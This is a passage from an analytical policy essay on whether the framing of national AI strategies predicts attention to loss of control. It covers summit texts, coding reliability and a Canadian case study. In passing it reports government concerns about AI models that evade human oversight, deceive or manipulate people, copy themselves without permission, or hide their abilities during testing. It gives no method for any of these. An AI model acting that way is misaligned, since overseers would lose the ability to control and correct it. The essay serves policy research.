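There is better evidence that developers are only part of the explanation. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, a smaller group of governments discussed safety testing with ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU. Only three of the ten countries, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, were home to any of these companies. The other seven were Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. China is not on the list, although it had AI developers and had signed the summit's main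 declaration. Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU supported the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Political ties to the United States and the United Kingdom explain the group's membership better than the companies' locations do.

### Dates and changes of government

About two-thirds of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded date from 2022 or earlier, before most officials had seen a chatbot that could write competently. Eighteen date from 2019, more than from any other year. It would be unfair to treat the omission of loss of control from a 2019 strategy as a sign of how its framing affects a government's thinking.

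A strategy's publication date is a confounder because framing changed over the same years as attention to loss of control. In Wang's account, American policymakers treated AI as a promising technology in 2017, a matter of national security in 2019, and a global contest for leadership in 2024. If other governments made a similar shift, older strategies will tend to promise growth and omit loss of control, while newer ones will tend to mention both security and frontier risks. A study that pooled all the years would then find a link between security framing and attention to loss of control even if neither influenced the other.

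In Brazil, the effect of a strategy's date is hard to separate from the effect of a change of government. Brazil's 2021 strategy emphasised AI's effects on society and public services. Its 2024 plan was the country's first official document to connect AI with national sovereignty, and it described other countries' strategies as "a race for dominance with geopolitical implications". Wang attributes the change to the spread of generative AI. But Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had also replaced Jair Bolsonaro as president in January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, and a left-wing government might have emphasised digital sovereignty anyway. France moved in the same direction while Macron remained president, which slightly favours Wang's explanation. The changes of government in the United Kingdom and the United States raise the same difficulty.

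A strategy's date is also confounded with its country's income. Half of the AI strategies that governments launched or announced in 2023 came from low- and middle-income countries, according to an analysis of a global ranking, *The Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index (GARI)* (2025). A later strategy is more likely to reflect what people learned from ChatGPT, but it is also more likely to come from a government with few technical experts. These influences work in opposite directions, so a simple comparison of strategies from before and after 2022 could find no difference in attention to loss of control even if both date and income mattered.

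### Income and state capacity

The most recent comparison of countries' preparations for frontier AI is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its writing group, from Chinese institutions, used public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators, ranging from safety research to public understanding of AI. The 13 high-income countries were substantially better prepared than the other 11, but the eight upper-middle-income countries did about as well overall as the three poorer ones. The World Internet Conference concludes that income is associated with readiness but does not fully explain it.

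Capacity matters most for the work that would help with loss of control. About two-thirds of the 24 countries have reasonably stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and a government can write a standard with a few lawyers and a consultation. Fewer than 40% have such arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, which need years of funding and teams of specialists who know how to test, for example, whether a model hides its abilities. Only about a fifth have them for controlling how AI systems are deployed and what they have permission to do.

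Still, a country's general readiness for AI is a poor proxy for its attention to loss of control. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which covers 40 countries, also rates developed countries as better prepared, but it found planning for existential risks weak nearly everywhere. Wealth seems to help governments administer AI competently in general, but only some rich governments apply that competence to loss of control.

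Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (2026), provide some of the best statistical support for the sceptical view, although they had a different purpose. They compared several international indices of AI readiness and digital government and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about 76% of the variation, meaning that countries that do well on one index tend to do well on all of them. They also looked at what happened around the time a country adopted its first AI strategy, allowing for fixed differences between countries and trends common to all of them. The effects on their measures of governance and diplomacy were small and statistically uncertain.

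This test measured the effect of having a strategy at all, over a few years, on outcomes such as the quality of online public services. It did not cover loss of control, and its uncertain result does not show that strategies have no effect. But if publishing an entire strategy changes so little that researchers can measure, there is reason to be wary of claims that its emphasis changes a lot.

CERRE argues that a state needs both the will and the ability to control AI, and that a state with only one leaves the decisions to companies. Kenya may have lacked the ability. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Seoul ministerial statement in 2024, both of which discuss problems of control. But its 2025 strategy concentrates on becoming Africa's leading AI hub, and Iluobe and Selvan found that African strategies in general hardly mention long-term risks from advanced systems. Kenya's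 diplomats had clearly come across the idea of loss of control. A lack of people and money would explain why it went no further, but so would a focus on growth, and Kenya's case can't show which it was.

### Experts and officials

Small groups of people write national strategies, though the texts can look like the considered view of an entire state. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, analysed 22 European strategies and observed three drafting committees over six months. They found that the drafters crafted the values in these texts intentionally, for both the public and other officials, and used fear, hope and pride to create a sense of urgency. A committee that wants ministers to act might choose whatever framing the ministers respond to. The framing would then be evidence about its audience, but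 only weak evidence of what the government will do.

A committee member who happened to know people in AI safety could also add a mention of loss of control to a document, regardless of its framing. India's guidelines might be an example, since Abhishek Aggarwal, one of their drafters, also belongs to the network of experts behind Singapore's research agenda.

That network extends across all three framings. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, co-led the World Internet Conference's programme with two experts from Beijing. Ó hÉigeartaigh also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, as did people from the EU's AI Office, Singapore's digital ministry and Tsinghua University. When such people advise their own governments, a rights-centred regulator, a growth-centred ministry and a security-centred party-state may all hear about the same risk in nearly the same words.

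It is difficult to show that the experts changed anything. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists called IDAIS, credits the international summits with the AI safety institutes that governments have set up. But the statement also calls for more summits, so the scientists had an interest in saying that the earlier ones had worked. Governments that already worry about loss of control are also the most likely to invite experts on it, which would again be reverse causation.

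### What governments signed at four summits

Governments also copy each other, which may affect both their framing and their attention to loss of control. The European Commission's plan of December 2018 called on every member state to have an AI strategy by the middle of 2019. Bucher and colleagues note that not all of them met the deadline, but it may help explain why 2019 was the busiest year for new strategies. In Africa, Faveri and Bhasin found only two goals in national strategies that were missing from the African Union's strategy. A few African countries had published theirs first, so the Union and its members may have influenced each other.

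Language about loss of control spread mainly through a series of international AI summits. The texts that governments adopted there allow an unusually direct test of the sceptical view, because governments with very different framings considered the same wording.

| Summit | What the text says about control | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | 28 countries and the EU, including China, India, the UK and the US |
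| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Severe risks from models that could "evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU, including India, the UK and the US, but without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing specific | Over 50 countries, including China and India, and the European Commission, but not the UK or the US |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing specific; it mentions only "potential security aspects" | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including China, India, Russia, the UK and the US |

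*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and encouraged developers to explain how they would prevent "issues of control". Signatories included the rights-centred EU, growth-centred India, Japan and Singapore, and security-centred China, so framing did not decide who was willing to sign.

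The Seoul statement is the most specific of the four. Ministers recognised that a model might evade its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without human permission. They also promised to work with developers on safeguards such as meaningful human oversight. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. TC260 published a fuller description of uncontrollable AI only four months later, so a lack of interest in the subject doesn't explain China's absence.

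According to Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit*, discussion of AI's risks was sidelined in Paris in favour of inclusion and sustainability. The German research institute GIGA describes a clash at the summit between the EU's human-rights-centred model and an American delegation that emphasised national security and economic growth. The dispute over framing therefore affected who signed the Paris text, but that text no longer contained anything specific about loss of control.

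Nearly everyone agreed again at New Delhi, but on a text that required very little. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) is mostly about access to AI, skills and growth, and its section on security favours voluntary measures led by industry. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as having widened the subject from frontier risks to development. AI systems had become far more capable since 2023, so those risks had not gone away.

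The host is the most obvious explanation for the change. The United Kingdom had called a summit about safety, and India called one about impact. This is a problem for the sceptical view, because it suggests that the host's framing can decide whether a summit discusses loss of control at all. But India itself had not necessarily stopped paying attention to the risk. It signed the passage on evading oversight in Seoul, and its own guidelines listed loss of control as a risk only three months before the New Delhi summit.

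Signing also commits a government to little, and what governments did afterwards varied greatly. The EU put Bletchley's phrase about control into a recital of the AI Act, alongside a binding duty on developers. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the same declaration, but their strategies reflect little of that phrase. The African Union's priorities, however, appear throughout its members' strategies. New ideas therefore seem to spread best when they suit what a government already wants or is able to do, and the summit texts are not enough to separate willingness from ability.

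### Framing as a choice of instrument

Even if circumstances decide whether a government acts on loss of control, as the sceptics argue, its framing may still decide what kind of action it takes. CERRE finds roughly the same objectives in every jurisdiction it studied, including preventing harm, protecting rights, promoting innovation and national security, but the jurisdictions differ in which they prioritise when these conflict. Governments will tend to choose legal duties if they put rights first, guidance and testing services if they put growth first, and standards and emergency plans if they put security first.

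Governments agree on aims far more often than on means, a pattern Faveri and Bhasin call "divergence-within-convergence". Of the 74 strategies they coded, 71 support national AI research and 68 endorse the ethical use of AI, but fewer than 30 focus on laws and regulation.

The governments that signed at Bletchley have since diverged in this way. The World Internet Conference lists comprehensive legislation in the EU, and separate Chinese rules for generative AI, labelling, human-like chatbots and agents. Japan has a law to promote AI, with guidelines for business, and Singapore has a "sandbox" where organisations can try ways of evaluating generative AI. The UK's AI Security Institute had published results from tests of more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025. Most of these measures cover much more than loss of control, but each government would use its own to deal with it.

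The attention scale in effect ranks instruments, so framing will correlate with a government's score even if it affects only the choice of instrument. A rights-centred government might reach level 4 and a growth-centred one level 3 even though their officials were equally worried and spent the same amount. The correlation would be real, but it would not reflect a difference in concern.

A sceptic can answer that instruments have causes other than framing, such as the EU's product-safety law and China's system for managing disasters. South Korea makes it harder to match instruments to framings. It is at least as eager as Japan to build up its industry, yet it has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. The act's full title mentions both developing AI and establishing trust in it.

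I find the reply about instruments more convincing than the stronger claim that framing creates concern, but the reply needs better evidence than strategy texts can provide.

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, concludes that national strategies steer institutions towards particular priorities and make some risks more visible than others. It also warns that strategies are better evidence of what governments intend than of what they do.

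The choice of policy instrument can matter long after the framing that led to it has faded. Parliament and the member states have to agree before the EU can weaken a legal duty, whereas a ministry can withdraw a voluntary guide quickly and on its own.

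## Can a strategy's framing be coded reliably?

To test whether framing affects attention to loss of control, researchers must first sort strategies by their framing. They do this by coding, which means assigning passages or whole documents to defined categories so they can be counted and compared. Coding is reliable if different people following the same instructions put the same document in the same category.

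There is decent evidence that people can agree on which topics a policy document covers, but much less that they can agree on whether rights, growth or security matters most in it. The four views of framing are about which of these matters most.

### Three ways to code a text

The main coding methods would treat a strategy sentence such as "Citizens will be able to challenge what an algorithm decides about them" very differently.

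A person coding the sentence with a codebook, a list of categories with definitions, might record "human rights". A human reader can use the context, such as a surrounding paragraph about persuading people to use online services. But reading is slow, and another person may choose a different category. Software can also apply a codebook. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot that did this for the risks covered in over 950 AI governance documents.

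Topic modelling needs no codebook. Software finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same documents, and treats each document as a mixture of topics. It ignores word order, so our sentence would contribute only the words "citizens", "challenge", "algorithm" and so on. The researcher chooses the number of topics and names them, so the results depend partly on the researcher's judgement. One model of 31 strategies used three topics, while *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* found six narratives in the AI policies of 33 countries. One advantage of topic models is that a country can belong to several groups. In work by Singh, Dua and Shehu (2026), as summarised by George Mason University, Spain appears in both a Latin American cluster and an EU one.

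Topic models are poorly suited to finding mentions of loss of control, because they do not account for what a phrase refers to. Chinese officials used "loss of control" for both AI systems that escape their operators and ordinary accidents, and a topic model could not distinguish the two uses.

The third method scores texts by similarity of meaning. Software typically turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and then measures how close each passage is to a theme. The sentence about algorithms could score high on "legal rights" without containing either word. However, a sentence that rejects a theme, such as "rights must not slow innovation", may also score high on it because the sentence is still about that theme.

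### What Faveri and Bhasin counted

Faveri and Bhasin applied a codebook to 74 national strategies available in English. They drew up their categories while reading the documents, then read each document again and copied the passages that supported each code into a spreadsheet. Finally, they recorded each code as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Code | Strategies (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical use of AI, as a principle | 68 | 92% |
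| Building national capacity, as a goal | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader, as a goal | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights, as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security, as a goal | 15 | 20% |

A strategy with one sentence on human rights gets the same 1 as a strategy organised around them, so the counts of 23 for human rights and 15 for security don't show how many strategies are centred on those goals. If 59 strategies aim at leadership and 23 mention human rights as a goal, at least eight must do both. The true overlap is probably higher, because the codebook lists human rights under the broader goal of becoming an AI leader. Rights also appear separately as a principle, so a coder has to decide whether a sentence states an aim or a limit. The security code covers "law and order" as well as national security, so a plan to help the police catch fraudsters could count.

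A code that is present in 92% of documents can also hardly help to predict anything, because almost no governments are left for comparison, and it reveals little about what a government will do. Digital Action's *New Report* (2026) found plenty of ethical language in eight countries in the Middle East and North Africa, but weak, voluntary or absent safeguards. Iluobe and Selvan graded African strategies from low to high, which at least recorded emphasis.

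Which strategies are left out may matter as much as how the rest are coded. Faveri and Bhasin report excluding 11 strategies that were not in English, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as written in other languages. Six of these are in Spanish, from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay, so Latin America may be badly under-represented. Governments that publish in English may also differ from the rest. Translations are partly meant for foreign investors and diplomats, which could make growth look more prominent than it is at home, though nobody seems to have checked this.

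Researchers can include documents in other languages. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of Gulf states, used professional translations of the Arabic documents, checked them by having them translated back into Arabic, and built a glossary of AI terms in both languages.

The security count may also be low because governments write about security in documents that do not qualify as national AI strategies. Faveri and Bhasin give the example of Canada's 2026 defence industrial strategy, which covers AI throughout.

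Sources disagree even about which countries have a strategy. Iluobe and Selvan coded a Moroccan document as cautious. Faveri and Bhasin list Morocco among the countries still writing a strategy, and Digital Action found in September 2026 that Morocco had not published the relevant policies. Digital Action could not find Tunisia's strategy, although the government and the media had referred to it.

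Faveri and Bhasin do not report how many people coded the documents or how often the coders agreed, but someone else could check their decisions using the saved passages. Their results are a useful rough inventory of what strategies contain, but they do not measure framing.

### Clusters without security

In *How countries write their AI futures* (May 2026), Antoine and Chalmers tried to measure what national AI strategies emphasize. They took the latest strategy of each of 56 countries from x.Machina, a database they co-founded, and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores do not depend on particular keywords, so strategies can score similarly even if they use different vocabulary. An algorithm then sorted the countries into four clusters.

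| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (ethics and regulation), the largest | Canada, France, Germany, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Italy, Sweden, UK, US |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, Estonia, Greece, India, Japan, Singapore |
| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

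Antoine and Chalmers use these results to argue against the common idea that countries follow an American, European or Chinese model. They have a good case for Europe, because EU members appear in all four clusters although the same AI Act binds them all. A researcher who assumed that every EU member had a rights-centred strategy would be treating EU law as evidence of what national governments wrote.

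China's grouping with India and Japan is less surprising given that none of the eight themes covers security or stability. None is specifically about rights either, although the ethics theme presumably picks up some language about them. Mark and Morison saw stability as the problem that Chinese policy tries to solve, so the scoring may miss what sets China apart. The clusters therefore can't show whether China's framing is security-centred. They do suggest that China's strategy resembles India's and Japan's in its economic and public-sector aims, which fits Sheehan and Singer's view that China gives more weight to development than to risk.

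Another limit is that two governments can write about ethics at similar length and mean very different things by it. Germany and Saudi Arabia fall in the same cluster, but Saudi Arabia was one of the countries where Digital Action found ethical language without adequate safeguards.

This gap in the categories is common. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, compared 25 national strategies on eight "pillars", such as public investment, workforce and ethics, but neither security nor human rights has its own pillar. Radu concludes that a pro-innovation approach dominates, which may well be true, but a study with so many categories for promoting AI was likely to find that.

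The topic-model study of 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 did include security. Its researchers combined the model with a manual count of 13 functions of the state, which they grouped under development, promotion and control. They put national security under "control", together with ethics, regulation and data. A government worried about biased hiring software and one worried about foreign spies would therefore both count as interested in control, although answering this question requires separating those two framings.

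The model's results also differ from the x.Machina clusters. The control topic made up over 70% of the strategies of Denmark, Estonia, Germany, New Zealand and Sweden. Antoine and Chalmers put only Germany and New Zealand in the large ethics and regulation cluster. They put Denmark and Sweden in the growth-oriented cluster, and Estonia in the same cluster as China. Some of these governments may have published new strategies in the meantime, so the differences are not necessarily due to the method. But the two studies still differ on whether Denmark's government emphasises control or growth.

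Small differences can also decide a country's category. In the topic model, Uruguay's strategy was 43% control and 40% development, so calling it a control strategy is correct but not very informative.

A country's framing can also depend on which document is coded. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan for the United States and acknowledge that the country's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would place it elsewhere on their map. They consider this "part of the point", because governments write policy texts for particular purposes at particular times. That is reasonable when describing global policy, but it is a serious problem when testing whether framing predicts attention to loss of control. A researcher could change the American framing, and perhaps the result, by picking another official document, so the rule for choosing documents has to be set before coding begins.

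### How much do coders agree?

The usual check on a codebook is to have two people code the same documents separately and compare their answers. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers that match, but it can mislead because some matches occur by chance. If two people each assigned "ethical use" at random to 92% of strategies, they would agree about 85% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far two coders exceed chance agreement, as a share of the most they could exceed it by:

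kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two coders decide whether each of 50 strategies is security-centred:

| | B: security-centred | B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: security-centred | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A: not | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

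The two coders agree on 42 of the 50 strategies, or 84%. Each calls 20% of the strategies security-centred, so by chance both would say yes 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would say no 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.50.

That is much less impressive than 84%, because most of the coders' agreement is about strategies that are obviously not security-centred. Of the 14 strategies that at least one coder called security-centred, the coders agreed on only six. The example is fairly realistic, since about 20% of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded have national security as a goal. If each coder had instead put half of the strategies in the category, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

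How high kappa should be is a matter of convention. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) uses thresholds that the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff set for alpha, a related measure. Results above 0.8 count as reliable, those between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is insufficient. The paper also cites a finding that only about one in nine qualitative papers reports agreement between coders, so Faveri and Bhasin are not unusual in omitting it.

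For *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), two researchers independently answered 28 yes-or-no questions about each of 36 documents and agreed 86.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. After settling their disagreements, they asked an AI model to check their work. It proposed changes to 145 of 1,080 entries, and the researchers accepted 60, so they had missed some things even after discussing their differences.

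But those researchers asked which topics each document covered and deliberately excluded its attitude to AI. Deciding which of a strategy's several aims matters most is harder, so coders would probably agree less on framing.

Coding can be more reliable with fewer categories. In *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), AI models coded 40 turns from emotional-support conversations. Average kappa was 0.63 with ten categories and 0.72 after the researchers merged them into three. This favours a simple division into rights, growth and security over a codebook with dozens of entries. Still, the choice of which categories to merge matters, as the "control" theme showed.

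Poor reliability can hide a real link between framing and attention. Suppose half of all governments have a security framing, and 70% of those are attentive to loss of control, compared with 30% of the others. The true gap is 40 percentage points. If a coder misclassifies a random fifth of each group, the measured gap shrinks to 24 points. Two coders who independently made that many mistakes would have a kappa of only 0.36. With fewer than 100 countries to study, a smaller gap is also easier to mistake for chance.

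Coding errors that are not random can create a false link between framing and attention to loss of control. For example, a coder who knows that a government has a well-funded AI safety institute may notice every mention of danger in its strategy.

### A hard case: Canada's 2026 strategy

Canada published a new national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. It is a good test because it contains strong evidence for several framings, and careful readers have already described it in different ways.

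The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls security and safety "paramount", with privacy and online safety among its examples. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) emphasises trust and sovereignty. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary for businesses, begins with AI's central place in economic strategy and the government's targets for adoption, jobs and productivity.

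One way to code a frame is to divide it into parts. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) follows the communication scholar Robert Entman, who held that a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. The table applies these four parts to the text of *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

| Part of the frame | What the Canadian government writes | What it suggests |
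|---|---|---|
| Problem | Only 12% of businesses used AI in the year to mid-2025, and foreign companies provide much of the infrastructure | Growth, sovereignty |
| Cause | Low AI literacy and low trust hold back adoption, and Canada lacks computing power of its own | Growth, sovereignty |
| Moral judgement | AI must serve Canadians, "not the other way around" | Rights |
| Remedy | New privacy and online safety laws, help with training and finance, and Canadian data centres | Rights, growth, sovereignty |

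The case for a rights framing is stronger than the law firm's summary suggests. The government calls trust the "north star" of the strategy. The first of its six pillars covers protecting people and democracy, and includes a promise of a law making privacy a fundamental right. A coder who relied on the order of the chapters or the government's own description would probably choose rights.

The explanation of why trust matters points the other way. The government writes that "Trust makes adoption possible", and its diagram of the strategy connects trust, opportunity and sovereignty through adoption. Of the 11 outcomes the strategy promises, one is about protecting people from harm and two are mainly about sovereignty. The other eight concern skills, jobs, access to AI tools, economic output, business adoption (60% of businesses using AI by 2034) and similar benefits. Spending is similarly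 balanced, with C$50 million for the AI Safety Institute and C$700 million for a fund that gives smaller companies affordable computing power.

Under the definitions used here, the strategy is therefore growth-centred, with sovereignty as a strong second theme and rights third. This result depends on the rule that a value counts as the main framing only if the government presents it as an end, and not chiefly as a means to something else. The rule is open to challenge, because a government that cares about privacy for its own sake might still describe it as good for business to win over business. A coder who counted promised laws instead of promised outcomes could also reasonably put rights first.

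Antoine and Chalmers placed Canada in their ethics and regulation cluster, but they published a week before its new strategy came out, so their result can't be used as a second opinion on that strategy.

Coding the strategy for loss of control also requires judgement. The phrase does not appear, so a keyword search would give the strategy a 0 on the attention scale, but a human reader would notice a passage on LawZero, a Canadian non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which is developing AI to oversee the agents that leading companies deploy. The government also promises to support research on models "built with safety at their core". Together, these passages justify a 1 for the document. Canada as a whole could score 3 if its safety institute spent some of its money on loss of control, but the strategy mentions only plans for work on emerging risks, technical research and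 model evaluations.

### Is sovereignty a fourth framing?

Canada's government treats dependence on foreign technology as a problem in its own right. It worries that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw the platforms Canadians rely on. This concern is hard to code as growth, because building domestic data centres may cost more than renting foreign ones. It is also not quite security in the usual sense, since some of the suppliers come from allied countries.

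Other evidence suggests that sovereignty deserves its own category. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) describes a turn to "sovereign AI" in countries such as South Korea and the UK, whose strategies generally treat any dependence on others as a weakness to eliminate. Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* is an ongoing study of strategies from 86 countries in many languages. Its preliminary results show frames about sovereignty and foreign dependence mainly in lower-income countries and middle powers. If sovereignty were just another word for security, we might expect to find it at least as often in the United States and China.

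The main objection to coding sovereignty as a framing is that governments mean different things by it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes sovereign AI strategies as ways for a country to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Those interests could be growth, security or the protection of rights. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* rejects self-sufficiency as a goal and defines sovereignty as the ability to act with "agency and choice". Both definitions concern who decides how AI is used and leave open what they will decide.

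This makes sovereignty look more like a means than an end, and under the rule applied to Canada it would seldom be the main framing. It still needs a separate code, because merging it with another framing could distort the results. If sovereignty were counted as a kind of security, France and Canada might move into the security-centred group. Both have state-backed institutes that evaluate AI models, so the group's average attention to loss of control could rise simply because of the new label. Counting sovereignty as growth would raise the growth-centred group's average instead. A cautious researcher would code it separately, then check whether the conclusion holds under each way of combining it with the other framings.

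A separate code would also prevent confusion over the word "control". When Canada's government writes about "sovereign control" of infrastructure, it means control by Canadians instead of foreigners. A data centre owned entirely by Canadians could still run a model that its operators could not stop. The Chinese term "controllable" is similarly ambiguous.

An emphasis on sovereignty might increase or reduce attention to loss of control. A government that distrusts foreign companies has a reason to build its own capacity to test their models. It may also be reluctant to burden a domestic developer that it has helped to create. Canada's strategy could support either effect, because it presents both LawZero and Cohere, which develops large language models, as national strengths.

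### What a sound codebook would require

A codebook for this question would need a few rules, fixed before anyone looked at the governments' records on loss of control:

1. **Choose documents by a stated rule.** The researchers should name every document and version they use. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, give their sample only as "15-20" strategies, which nobody could reproduce. Separate security strategies should get their own score, so that readers can see whether including them changes the result.
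2. **Code the parts before the whole.** Coders should record the problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy separately, with the supporting passages, before they choose a main framing. The instructions need worked examples and a rule for cases like Canada, where one value serves another.
3. **Measure emphasis and allow mixtures.** Zhumadilov finds that strategies typically combine several frames without one that dominates, and gives each document a distribution of emphasis. A strategy coded as 45% growth, 35% sovereignty and 20% rights contains more information than one coded as "growth".
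4. **Use at least two coders who work independently.** They should read the original language or a checked translation. The researchers should report kappa or alpha for each framing from before the coders discuss their disagreements, since an average over many easy codes could conceal poor agreement on security.
5. **Keep framing and attention apart.** The people who code a strategy's framing should not also score the government's attention to loss of control, and should not know that score.

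AI models make much of this easier, especially for strategies in languages that the researchers cannot read. But agreement among models shows only that they are consistent, as *Beyond Feeling Better* acknowledges about its own AI coders. Models with similar training could all mistake a slogan about trust for a commitment to rights. People still have to code a sample by hand, including some of the hard cases, and compare their answers with the models'.

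## Does attention track framing across countries?

A cross-country test needs both a reliable way to code framing and a measure of how much attention each government pays to loss of control, collected in the same way for dozens of countries. Nobody seems to have published such a measure of attention. The closest substitutes count words, topics or institutions, and all of them measure something slightly different from attention.

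### Counting words and topics

Word frequency is the crudest measure of attention. In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) calculated how often words such as "risk" and "safe" appeared in official AI documents from 11 countries and the EU. "Risk" made up 0.885% of the words in the EU's AI Act and the same share in Australia's documents. China's share was 0.046%, the lowest of the ten countries in their table. By this measure China would be the least attentive of the ten, although TC260 has described uncontrollable AI in more detail than most governments have.

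Koundouri and colleagues also found that none of the documents addresses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI whose general abilities match or exceed those of humans. That is a gap, but it doesn't show that governments are ignoring loss of control. The EU doesn't need the term "AGI" to oblige companies to manage systemic risks, and the Commission counts loss of control among those risks.

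Coding by topic should work better. Mylius and colleagues ran a pilot in which a language model applied a codebook to AI governance documents. According to CSET, they chose the model by comparing five candidates with six human reviewers on six documents. They picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it classify over 950 documents from the AGORA database. In April 2026 they extended the work to more than 1,000 documents. According to a summary of that update, they also replaced a five-point scale with three levels (no, minimal and good coverage) and rewrote the instructions to make the model less overconfident.

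The model performed best in a trial on only six documents, which may be partly luck. A systematic validation study is still under way, according to the page for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which presents the results. The Initiative warns of one known bias: the model tends to credit a document with covering a risk when the text merely contains a lot of language about governance. The model misread the category "governance failure" so badly that the Initiative told readers of *AI Governance Map*, an earlier version of the dashboard, to disregard that category's high ranking. A strategy full of general remarks about oversight could likewise be wrongly credited with addressing loss of control.

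The category closest to loss of control in this taxonomy is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The MIT AI Risk Initiative dashboard lists the five risks that the most documents cover, including security vulnerabilities and privacy, and the five that the fewest cover, including AI welfare and risks from several AI systems interacting. Conflicting goals are on neither list, so they rank between sixth and nineteenth of the taxonomy's 24 risks, and governments have not singled them out for neglect.

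But the category is broader than loss of control. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) defines it to include AI systems that act in conflict with "ethical standards", which could describe a chatbot that is rude but easy to switch off. Experts also interpret the category differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent objected that harm comes from the human values in a model, "not because AI has its own goals". Another counted any subtask an agent sets itself, for example while converting a database, as a goal if it leads to something the user did not want. A language model used to classify documents must apply one of these interpretations, and which one it applies could considerably change how many documents are counted as covering the risk.

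The larger obstacle is the sample. Most of the documents in AGORA come from the United States, and most of those are federal, so a comparison of countries would mostly measure how many American documents AGORA contains. It would also count documents that never had much effect, and a senator's failed bill on superintelligence could get the same mark as a working inspection regime. In the summary of the April update by Mylius and colleagues, only 44% of the documents classified as binding law are in force, while 43% are defunct and 12% are proposals.

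A forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, deals with that problem by scoring each policy on each risk and reserving the top score for enforceable provisions. Only 2% of the scores are that high, nearly all of them for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. If attention meant only enforceable duties, measuring it would be close to measuring whether a country belongs to the EU. That would make it hard to test whether framing predicts attention, because member states with very different national strategies would all get the same score.

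### Readiness in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 study comes closest to providing comparable data on many countries. Its writing group is Chinese-led, with members from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Conference itself. China is one of the 24 countries assessed, so the group was partly grading its own government. Readers can check some of its work because the Conference publishes the study's questions and the rules for turning answers into grades.

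The group asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an emergency plan that covers AI, and looked for answers in laws, official announcements and other public sources. Facts about laws and institutions are as of 31 August 2026. The answers determine each country's grade on each of the 22 indicators, from D to S (the highest). Countries with an A or an S have what the World Internet Conference calls "relatively stable arrangements".

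Five of the indicators bear on catastrophic and existential risks, a category in which the group places loss of control, deception and self-replication:

| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
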